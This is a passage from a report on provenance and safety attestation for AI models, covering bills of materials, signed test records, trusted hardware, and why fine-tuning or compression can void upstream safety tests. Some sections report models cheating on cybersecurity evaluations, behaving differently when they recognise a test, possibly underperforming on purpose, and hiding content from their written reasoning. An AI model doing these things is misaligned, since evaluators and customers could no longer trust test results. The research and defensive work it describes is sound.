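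Provenance records can also help trace the effects of tampering. If somebody changes a dataset after its owner has signed it, the digest no longer matches, and everything that depends on the dataset needs to be checked again. Safronov and colleagues present this as a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in training data. It works only if the poisoning happens after signing, because a dataset that was already poisoned when its owner signed it would still match its digest.

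A flaw in one component is enough to justify a warning about the whole system, since a false alarm only leads to some extra checking. To vouch that the system is unaltered, the software has to confirm that every component is unaltered. Neither rule works for safety results, because a base model that passes a dosing test may still become unsafe when someone trains it further. The paper's four use cases cover the declaration of training data, poisoning, tampering and software flaws, and none of them involves passing on a safety test result. The paper also cautions that a "trusted" component is not necessarily secure.

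Safronov and colleagues seem too harsh on the older formats. They describe SPDX as treating datasets like generic files and CycloneDX as having no systematic way to connect datasets to particular models, but SPDX 3.0 has a profile for datasets, and CycloneDX model cards can refer to separate dataset records. The real advantage of Trusted AI Bill of Materials is that it builds signatures and digests into every link, whereas the other formats let producers leave them out.

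### The G7 minimum elements

With several formats available, customers also need to agree on what to ask for. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, led by Germany and Italy, drew up a list, *Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence: Minimum Elements*. According to the guidance, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) did the work between August 2025 and February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* dates the list's publication to 12 May 2026, while the French agency's notice, ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated 13 May. Accounts that give a 2025 date are referring to an earlier paper that only sketched the idea, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the German agency, BSI, dates to 12 June.

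The guidance has 50 elements in seven clusters, which cover the bill of materials itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators. These elements supplement the usual ones in a software bill of materials, and none is mandatory.

For a model, the elements include its producer, licence, training methods and digest. If the person writing the record has no access to the model file, as would normally be the case when an integrator uses someone else's model through an API, they should mark the digest "unknown". A general "model description" covers lineage, along with the model's abilities and known limitations. The base model's digest has no separate element.

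The G7 list has no separate element for safety tests either. The closest is "security metrics", and the example given is robustness against manipulation by outsiders. The fine-tuner could fill in all 50 elements without mentioning doses, unless it thought to list the missing test as a limitation. The gap is understandable because cybersecurity agencies wrote the list, but a customer who asks for "the G7 elements" may not get what it needs to judge an overdose risk.

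Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum, and that some of its elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They count 48 elements, two fewer than the document contains. In their view, the field still has no widely accepted baseline, even though several companies sell AIBOM tools and more than one major contractor claims to produce AIBOMs already. They would start with a shorter list that most companies could complete.

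### How much of the record developers fill in

Most evidence about provenance records in practice comes from Hugging Face, where researchers can download the descriptions of public models in bulk. Private records that companies exchange under contract may be better, but nobody seems to have measured them.

Few developers record lineage in a form that software can read. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on the site on 8 August 2025. The metadata listed a base model for 29.6 per cent of them and a training dataset for 7.1 per cent. A model trained from scratch has no base model to declare, so a missing entry is not always an omission. The dataset figure is harder to excuse, since every trained model had training data.

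In their study of models with known security problems, Nguyen and colleagues used the same base-model field to trace how those problems might spread. Developers had declared a base model for 3,765 (22.2 per cent) of the flagged models. They also found 419 models whose developers had declared a flagged model as the base. The true number is probably higher, because the count misses any model whose developer left the field blank.

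One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned versions. Only four of the 24 had moved to a safer file format, and scanners had not examined most of them. The warning was attached to the original model, so a developer who looked up a fine-tuned version might never have seen it.

Erfan and colleagues measured how complete an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) could be if a program wrote it from what developers had already published. From 2,942,466 models, they kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and ran an open-source AIBOM generator on each. Every required field was complete, but those fields hold little more than the format's basic structure and the model's identity, which a generator can fill in by itself. Fields that depend on the developer, including limitations and responsible use, were often thin or missing. The method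 can also miss information that a developer published somewhere the generator doesn't search.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, and 75.2 per cent had what the paper calls safety-specific fields. This figure does not measure how many models had safety test results. Much of the analysis relied on searches for safety-related keywords, and a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content" is not a test result. The paper found that safety sections often gave no test method and no observed failures.

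The study also found practically no relationship between how often a model is downloaded and how thoroughly it is documented. Documentation varied more by developer. Model cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many safety terms, while those for Qwen models tended to contain few. Since Qwen has the largest family of derivatives, many fine-tuners start with relatively little safety documentation to pass on.

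Fine-tuned models may be even worse documented. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used a small language model to check whether 388 model cards for versions of Qwen3-1.7B documented the task, the training method, the dataset and any safety aims or measures. At most 26 cards, just under 7 per cent, covered all four. The language model may have misjudged some cards, but a keyword filter had probably already removed some of the emptiest. Stating a safety aim was enough to meet the safety criterion, so the share with actual test results can only be lower.

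### How often a record survives reuse

A good record is of little use to the pharmacy chain if the integrator doesn't pass it on. No study seems to have measured how often safety records get from a model to an application. The nearest evidence concerns copyright notices, which permissive open-source licences require people to keep when they redistribute someone's work.

Jewitt and colleagues traced these notices from datasets to models and then to applications. They kept Hugging Face models with at least one "like", along with those models' ancestors, and looked for the ones with declared training data. They then searched GitHub for Python programs that loaded the models, excluding projects with no stars. This gave them 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

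Of 4,077 models labelled with a common permissive licence, only 132 (3.2 per cent) came with both the full licence text and a copyright notice. Among 2,104 links from such fully documented models to applications, the application's files contained the model's notice in 121 cases (5.75 per cent). Notices were kept more often between datasets and models, in 16 of 58 cases, but that sample is too small to support a strong conclusion.

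The 2,104 links led back to a fairly small group of models, so a few popular ones may have had a large effect on the 5.75 per cent figure. The software looked for the exact words of the notice, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and would have missed a paraphrase. Many applications also download a model when they run instead of including a copy. Their developers may have had no duty to reproduce the notice, so the figure is not a rate of licence violations.

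Licence notices are also only a proxy for safety records. A notice is a few lines long, any developer can copy it without understanding the model, and programmers have had decades to get used to doing so. A safety record is longer and harder to interpret, and no common permissive licence requires anyone to pass it on. These differences suggest that developers keep safety records even less often than licence notices. But an integrator building a medical product has much more reason to keep a dosing test than a copyright line, and may keep it in a private file that no search of GitHub would find. The audit shows that developers often drop even a short, simple record, but it doesn't measure how often they keep safety tests.

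Developers also have to check the records that do survive. Nguyen and colleagues studied 1,156 Python files from 817 projects and found that developers don't check where flagged models came from. They turned each file into a graph of how the program used the model's name, then used software to extract the most common structures. This method finds common habits well, but it could miss a check that only a few careful developers made, or one that ran in a separate program before the application started.

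## Turning a safety test into a signed record

An integrator checking a model's safety record would often find only a sentence in a model card, such as "no failures on 500 dosing prompts". Before relying on that claim, the integrator would need to know exactly which model the developer tested, under what conditions, and what counted as a failure. An attestation can record those details, but showing that they are true requires further evidence.

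### What the record needs to contain

The record should identify the model by its digest, so that a company later in the supply chain can check whether it has the model that was tested. Customers of a hosted model don't receive the model file, so they can't compute its digest. The provider can give them a dated version name and promise not to change the model behind it, but they can't check whether it keeps that promise.

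The digest doesn't cover the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) or any filters around the model. If the base developer tested the model with the instruction "never exceed the licensed maximum dose" and an integrator replaces this with its own instructions, the integrator is using a configuration that nobody tested. The record should include the system prompt, or a digest of it, and list the filters used in the test.

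Test sets also change as people correct and extend them, so the record needs a version and a digest for the prompts. Publishing the prompts lets readers judge them, but developers may then train later models on them, deliberately or not, and those models could pass from memory. A tester that publishes only a digest can keep the prompts secret and still prove later which ones it used. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, caution that a score on a secret test means nothing by itself. It can still be useful for comparing two models on the same test, or when a trusted body such as a regulator runs the test.

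Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead a model to recommend a safe dose on one run and an overdose on the next. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran one compressed model on three computing set-ups, with 500 prompts per benchmark. The share of toxic answers ranged from 1.7 to 2.4 per cent and accuracy from 48.6 to 52.6 per cent. They attributed these differences to random sampling. The record should therefore give the sampling settings and the number of answers per prompt.

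Someone also has to decide which answers are failures. A pharmacist, a rule that compares numbers and another language model might grade "one or two tablets as needed" differently. If a model grades the answers, the record should identify that model too.

The result needs a margin of error. If a test of 500 prompts produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be only 5 per cent, so the limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05. The record should also describe the uses the tester intends the result to cover.

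An expiry date makes sense even for a downloaded model, which stays the same unless someone alters the file, because medical guidance changes. If a regulator lowers a maximum dose, an answer that the scorer accepted in January may recommend an overdose by June.

### The dosing test as an in-toto predicate

In-toto already has a predicate type for test results. in-toto gives it six fields: an overall result, a list of configuration files, a web address, and the names of the tests that passed, produced warnings or failed. That is enough for many ordinary software tests, which give the same answer every time. The dosing test needs more. If the base developer had signed its result, the record might have looked like this, with details such as the sampling settings made up for illustration:

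```
statement
  subject:         the base model, sha256 c04d...
  predicate type:  safety test result, draft       (proposed)

predicate, existing fields
  result:          PASSED
  configuration:   dosing prompts, version 1, sha256 e82a...
                   system prompt, sha256 19d0...
                   scoring guide, sha256 b46f...
  url:             address of the full answers and marks
  passed tests:    prompts 1 to 500
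  warned tests:    none
  failed tests:    none

predicate, proposed fields
  safeguards:      none, weights run without filters
  sampling:        temperature 0.7, one answer per prompt
  scorer:          two pharmacists, using the scoring guide
  estimate:        0 failures in 500, upper limit 0.6%
                   at 95% confidence
  tester:          the base developer
  tested on:       10 January
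  expires:         after one year, or when guidance changes
  intended use:    adult doses of common tablets, in English
  not covered:     children, injections, any version of
                   the model with further training
```

The scoring guide has to define "PASSED", since one developer might tolerate five failures and another none. Listing the prompts individually lets anyone who reruns the test see which answers changed as well as how many.

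The proposed fields need a new predicate type because software written for the existing one couldn't interpret them. in-toto's maintainers have vetted a set of predicates, and they invite people with other needs to look through the open requests first. Until a new type exists, a developer could put the extra details in an ordinary document and list it under "configuration" with its digest. People could then read the expiry date, but their software wouldn't enforce it.

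### Who vouches for the result

Anyone can fill in these fields. The proof behind them can come from the developer, an outside evaluator, or technology that ties the result to a particular run.

| Proof | Whom or what the reader has to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own signature | The developer | The developer could invent the result or choose the best of several runs |
| Outside evaluator's signature | The evaluator, and the access it received | Access is a matter of negotiation, and good evaluators are scarce |
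| Trusted hardware | The chip's maker, and whoever approved the test program | Slow and awkward in the prototypes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proving software | Enormous computing cost in the 2024 system described below |

A developer's signature may deter some lies, but South and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can still make up the outputs or the averages.

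A developer can also mislead customers with a genuine result, by repeating a test and reporting only a clean run. A model that gets one answer in 200 wrong, at random, has about an 8 per cent chance of getting through 500 prompts without a failure. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 57 per cent, and the developer can truthfully sign a record of that run. Requiring every run to go into a public log would help if the developer can't run the test privately first.

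An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to overstate a model's score. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Hugging Face service in which a developer submits a model and a trusted certifier computes the score and signs it. The certifier can measure only what it has tools for, and the developer must be willing to hand over the model and any private data the test needs.

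Large developers can negotiate more elaborate agreements. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it doesn't meet an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

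A test record signed by an outside evaluator should therefore describe the evaluator's access and any restrictions on what it could publish. The fine-tuner in the pharmacy example would probably struggle to attract an evaluator of this kind and might have to pay a consultant instead. Customers would then have to judge the consultant's independence for themselves.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an *enclave*, a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip computes a digest of the software it has loaded into the enclave and signs it with a key that never leaves the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues use this to let a developer and an auditor run a test together without trusting each other:

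1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the prompts.
2. An enclave starts from a publicly known software image and proves this to both sides.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score.
5. It signs a statement that ties the score to the digests of the model, test program and prompts, and sends the statement to a public log.

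If the developer also serves the model from an enclave, customers can check that the model answering them has the same digest as the tested model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident.

Their prototype ran on Amazon's servers with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters (learned numbers), which they compressed to fit. It processed 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, but by its own prices, that ratio is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost per token was about 48 times that of the graphics processor.

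Even with this overhead, a small test is affordable. At 200 tokens each, 500 dosing answers would total 100,000 tokens. At the prototype's speed and prices, generating them would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80, compared with eight minutes and 12 cents on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

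Compression complicates the result because the enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the uncompressed one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge benchmark and the uncompressed one 58.9 per cent, though they also differed in how much text they could handle at once.

Duddu and colleagues report a far smaller overhead for Laminator, their system on Intel chips. Computing the digests and signing the result added at most 0.35 per cent to the time for an accuracy test. The two papers' figures measure different things. Duddu and colleagues compared against a test already running in an enclave, so their figure leaves out any slowdown from the enclave itself. Their models were also tiny by current standards, with 12,000 to 14.7 million parameters.

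The chip will sign a result from any program, including one that always reports zero failures, so someone has to read the test program and publish the digest of the approved version. In Laminator's design, an outside endorser certifies which programs may be used to attest to which properties. Customers can also combine the attested score with a signed certificate for the test data, so a pharmacists' association could vouch for the dosing prompts without seeing the model.

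Customers also have to trust the company that made the chip. Researchers have found ways into several kinds of enclave, and an attacker with a leaked signing key could forge results. A developer can make forgery harder by running the test on hardware from several makers, but then a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a special chip. It is a piece of data that shows someone performed a computation correctly but doesn't reveal the secret inputs, which here are the model's weights. In South and colleagues' system, the developer translates the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints and runs each prompt as usual. The developer then computes a proof that weights with a particular digest turn the prompt into the output. Anyone can check the proof with a small public key.

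A proof takes far longer to produce than to check. South and colleagues tried a very small language model with 250,000 parameters. One proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to produce and 2.7 seconds to check, and the developer's side needed a 219-gigabyte key file. A language model requires a separate proof for every token. At that speed, proofs for the 100,000 tokens of the dosing test would take nearly nine years if they ran one after another, although many machines could share the work. The work also grows roughly in line with the number of operations, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32,000 times as many parameters as that small model.

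South and colleagues built their 2024 system to handle almost any type of model, so software designed for language models may be much faster. They also suggest giving the customer the answer immediately and proving it later, or proving only the answers that someone challenges. A pharmacy chain could then ask for proof of one suspicious dose instead of every answer the application has given.

The base model in the pharmacy example needs neither technology, because its weights are free to download. Anyone with the prompts and the scoring guide can rerun the test, and the main expense would probably be paying pharmacists to mark the answers. Technical proof is more useful when the developer keeps the weights private or the tester keeps the prompts secret.

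### A gate that checks the evidence

A company also needs a way to make sure its staff look at these records. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an automatic gate that every model, dataset or software package must pass before the company trains with it or deploys it. The supplier provides two sets of signed claims. Training claims cover the data, code, settings and computing environment. Release claims cover the file's identity and format, any code inside it, security scans, a summary of evaluations, and the permissions it needs to run.

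The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and scans for malicious code. It then allows the artifact, quarantines it for a person to examine, or blocks it, and records the reasons. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code. The gate quarantines the model and lists what the supplier would have to fix. If a trial run in an isolated environment shows the model trying to contact an outside server, the gate can block it.

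The integrator could add its own rule that admits a model for dosing advice only if there is an unexpired dosing test whose subject has the same digest as the model. The fine-tuned model's digest begins with 7be1 and the tested model's with c04d, so the gate would have quarantined the fine-tuned model, and someone would have had to decide whether the old result still applied. The integrator could then sign the decision as a SLSA verification summary for its customers.

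The integrator would have to set the rule, because the evaluation summary in the paper requires only minimal checks, such as a quick test that the model works. The gate also has no measured results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how many threats it catches, how much it slows the work, how often it stops harmless files and how much work quarantine creates for staff. That staff workload may decide whether companies keep using the gate. Few models come with complete records, so a strict gate would quarantine most of what developers download, and busy staff might start approving everything.

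### When a genuine test result misleads

All these methods can show only that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a particular score. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation guarantees which computation ran, but not that it was the right one. South and colleagues write that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, if none of the 500 prompts mentions children, even a perfect proof is no evidence of how the model handles children's doses.

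A model can also get a good score by cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They looked up answers online, got around network restrictions and probed the evaluation software. In less than half the cases where testers asked, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong. A hardware attestation of one of these runs would be valid even though the score was inflated. This kind of cheating is less of a worry for the dosing test if the model answers questions without tools. The tester should record what the model could access and whether anyone read the transcripts.

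### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test may mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

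An OpenAI study found that six models were worse at respecting warnings in a test than in similar situations in real programming work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the common fear that models behave well in tests and badly afterwards. How the models interpreted the test seems to have mattered, since a model has some reason to ignore a warning that could be a planted instruction. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly identified the test's purpose, but in 22.8 per cent when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions.

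The study matched tests to real cases only approximately and covered just six models. But it suggests that a customer can't correct for test awareness by lowering every safety score, since some scores may be too pessimistic. The scores were still somewhat useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

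The effect may be more serious when a model has a reason to hide something. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of release. Testers often look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. 凤凰网 also reports AISI's finding that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their written reasoning when told to. AISI did not measure how often they do this in ordinary use.

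Nearly all this evidence comes from the newest models, and much of it from tests in which a model has to choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. A model has less to gain from behaving differently in a test when asked for the maximum dose of a common tablet, so test awareness is probably a smaller problem for the dosing test than a poor choice of prompts. The tester could reduce test awareness further by using real pharmacists' questions, with names removed, in the format that the application would use. OpenAI does something similar with past conversations, and although its models sometimes detect inconsistencies in the simulated responses from software tools, a plain question about a dose needs no simulated tools.

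## When an upstream safety test no longer applies

The base developer tested its model on 500 dosing prompts without a failure, which puts the failure rate below about 0.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of independent prompts without a failure. It applies only to the tested model on prompts of the same kind, so the test gives no limit for a model with different weights.

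### The statistics of reusing a test

The calculation treats every prompt as a separate chance to fail. Suppose the 500 prompts covered only 50 medicines, with ten wordings each, and the model always got all ten wordings right or all ten wrong. The developer would have made only 50 separate checks, and the limit would be about 3/50, or 6 per cent.

To apply the result to the fine-tuned model, the integrator needs an extra assumption, such as that fine-tuning did not make the dosing answers worse. If the integrator is certain of this, the 0.6 per cent limit still applies. If it is only 80 per cent sure, its confidence in the limit drops from 95 to roughly 76 per cent (80 per cent of 95), because the new model could be arbitrarily bad if the assumption is wrong. Even a million clean answers from the base model couldn't raise that confidence above 80 per cent.

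*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a more careful version of this reasoning to self-driving cars that move to new operating conditions. It starts from a stated degree of belief that the car is no less safe in the new conditions and makes worst-case assumptions about the rest. Earlier evidence then reduces the amount of new testing needed, but beyond some point more of it makes little further difference. The paper leaves changes to the car's own software for future work. Fine-tuning is that kind of change, and experiments give good reason to doubt that a fine-tuned model is "no worse than before".

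### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose collections of instructions and answers. The data was innocuous, but on average both models gave more harmful answers afterwards.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the same two collections, without any safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and collection five times with different random seeds, then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests, ranging from hate speech to unqualified medical advice, each model fulfilled. The share of requests fulfilled rose substantially in every case. It rose far less when they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that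 the new content caused most of the increase.

The random seed also mattered. In the most extreme case, the Llama model fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another, after otherwise identical training. A fine-tuner therefore has to test the exact file it releases, because a second training run with the same data and settings may produce a noticeably different model.

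Several 2026 papers give figures from before and after fine-tuning. *SafeGene* (2026) covers five model families fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compares two Qwen models with medical versions of them, using Japanese conversations. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models that accept speech and other sound. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) covers a medical version of Qwen3-8B, tested on clinical cases.

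| Source | Model and training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeGene* | Five families, ordinary tasks | Successful attacks, average of three benchmarks | 32.21% | 39.91% |
| *JMedEthicBench* | Qwen3-8B, medical | Safety score (higher is safer) | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| *JMedEthicBench* | Qwen3-32B, medical | Safety score (higher is safer) | 6.40 | 4.85 |
| *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* | Three audio models, harmless recordings | Unsafe responses | Single digits | Up to 87.12% |
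| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, medical | Correct judgements reversed under contradiction | 27.3% | 50.0% |

The audio figure is the worst case, from specially selected recordings, so a typical fine-tuner should expect a smaller change, probably closer to the *SafeGene* average. The fine-tuned models in *SafeGene* also scored 90 per cent on their new tasks, so a company that tested only accuracy, like the fine-tuner in the pharmacy example, would have been satisfied with them.

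Most of these tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists attacks. A model could lose some of that caution and still calculate doses correctly. The Shen study, which is closer to the pharmacy's problem, used 240 clinical cases, each in a tidy version and in a version with a complication, such as irrelevant detail or a patient who denies drinking when blood tests suggest otherwise. When asked to identify the most urgent problem in tidy cases, the seven models did not differ significantly. With contradictory patients, the medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B reversed 14 of the 28 judgements it had first got right. The samples are small, though, and the reported significance test compares the fine-tuned model's answers with and without the contradiction, so it doesn't establish that this model reversed itself more often than the base model.

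Medical fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, and an integrator can't tell which has happened from the word "medical" or a good accuracy score. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one medical family, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the models it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. How the base developer made its model safe may also matter. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a small model learned safe behaviour from another model whose safety dated from its original training. The small model kept its safety better under later maths training than a version that had received its safety training at the end.

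### Compression

Companies often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, so it runs on cheaper hardware. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that models compressed to three bits per weight showed bias on 6 to 21 per cent of the test items on which they had shown none before.

Compressing a model can shift its safety behaviour in either direction. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), a four-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, while two Qwen models moved slightly towards compliance. The compressed Llama also refused more harmless requests that looked suspicious. An integrator therefore can't estimate a compressed model's safety by subtracting a fixed amount from the original's score.

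A compressed model may also look safe because it has become less capable. Shen and colleagues tested a four-bit version of Qwen3-32B that seldom reversed its judgements under pressure, partly because it missed relevant information in the cases. When they added irrelevant detail, its score for extracting the relevant information fell by 60 per cent. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for measuring safety and capability together in fine-tuned models, which makes sense for compressed models too.

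Some compression leaves the digest of the weights unchanged. An integrator can compress the model's temporary record of the conversation, or add a component that condenses long inputs before the model reads them. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), condensing the input cut one Mistral model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 62.82 to 10.9 per cent. Another version's rate fell from 20.51 to 8.97 per cent.

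*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) takes the prompts that the original system refused and measures the share that the compressed system answers. This measure is helpful for retests of this kind because it excludes prompts that the original never refused, which could dilute the result. For a dosing test, the equivalent is the share of previously acceptable answers that become failures.

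### New instructions, tools and connected components

An integrator can change an application's behaviour without altering the model. Neumann and Singh group such changes by whether they add information or abilities, alter how the model processes its input, bring in facts about the user, remove content, or change the presentation. Any of these could affect a dose. For example, a database might supply an outdated maximum dose, or a display template might show only the first line of "two tablets, or one for patients over 65".

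Tests of single components usually hold everything else constant, so they miss interactions between components. Tests of the whole application may catch a bad result without revealing its cause, and they can miss components that run only for certain inputs. AI agents make testing harder because they may choose their tools while they work, so the combination a customer uses may never have been tested. Neumann and Singh's argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often these interactions cause harm.

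Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of system prompts directly in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture that included examples of a model gaming its grading, all with one unusual system prompt. They then asked it unrelated questions, and another language model judged whether the answers were misaligned (broadly, harmful or hostile). Under the unusual prompt, 15.7 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 9.5 per cent under a similar prompt not used in training and 4.5 per cent under an ordinary assistant prompt. The weights and their digest were identical in all three cases.

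### Harms that arise only in combination

Suppose a hospital application combines a patient database with a model that calculates doses by weight. The database lists a patient's weight as 154 pounds but sends the model only the number. The model uses kilograms, so it calculates 2.2 times the correct dose, even though both components would pass their own tests.

Clarke and colleagues found a less obvious version of this problem in training data. In their simplest experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in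 German to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

They explain the result with a simple statistical model. In the first set of lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can attribute the German influence to either, and it favours the task. The ordinary lists show the same task without that influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. If *P* is the number of lists written for Michael and *C* the number of ordinary ones, the share of the German habit that the new model picks up is:

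*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *C*))

The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task (*a*) and to the name (*c*). With the paper's values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives 3 per cent for the first set alone and 76 per cent for the mixture. The experiment gave 0 and 72 per cent. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the close match is weak evidence for the explanation.

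The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. When Qwen3-8B was trained only on the examples of gaming, 6.7 per cent of its answers under the unusual system prompt were misaligned, not far above the untrained model's 4.3 per cent. Adding clean examples raised this to 15.7 per cent.

In a supply chain, two data suppliers could therefore each train a model on their own data, find nothing wrong and honestly report that. A fine-tuner who bought both datasets could still end up with a model that neither supplier had tested. The fine-tuner might also miss the problem, since a retest would reveal the German habit only if a prompt mentioned Michael.

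The language experiments used two small models and data the researchers built for the purpose. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the other data, and it was often weak or absent with general instruction data. The study shows that such combinations are possible, but not that they are common in commercial training. The researchers suggest removing features that identify the source, such as distinctive templates, before mixing data from several sources, but they haven't tested this.

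### Which upstream evidence survives

Some upstream evidence remains usable after a change, depending on what it describes.

| Upstream evidence | After further training | After a change around the model |
|---|---|---|
| The original training data contained something | Still true | Still true |
| The original training data lacked something | Still true, but the new data may contain it | Still true, but a connected database may supply it |
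| Refusal rates, dosing errors, bias scores | Measure again | Measure again |
| The model lacked a dangerous ability | May no longer hold | May no longer hold, especially with new tools |
| The model had a known weakness | Assume it remains until a test shows otherwise | Same |

Facts about the original training data remain true after later training. If the base developer used an old medicines handbook, the fine-tuned model still descends from a model trained on that handbook. But fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, so a new test is needed to find out whether it still repeats the handbook's errors.

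A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability may no longer hold after someone modifies the model. Williams and colleagues discuss work by Davidson and colleagues on ways of improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning and better use of tools. Most of these methods raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. If a base developer reports that its model can't carry out a certain cyberattack but that the next, larger model probably could, a downstream company might be able to give the current model that ability at low cost.

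The amount of extra training is a poor guide to whether a safety test still applies. The European Commission uses a threshold of one third of the original model's training computation to decide when a modifier counts as the provider of a new model. In the pharmacy example, the extra training was far below that threshold, yet the dosing result no longer held.

### How car makers reuse safety components

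Car makers face a similar problem when they buy chips and software from suppliers who don't know which cars the parts will go into. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical manufacturers' association, explains how the supplier and the integrator divide the work:

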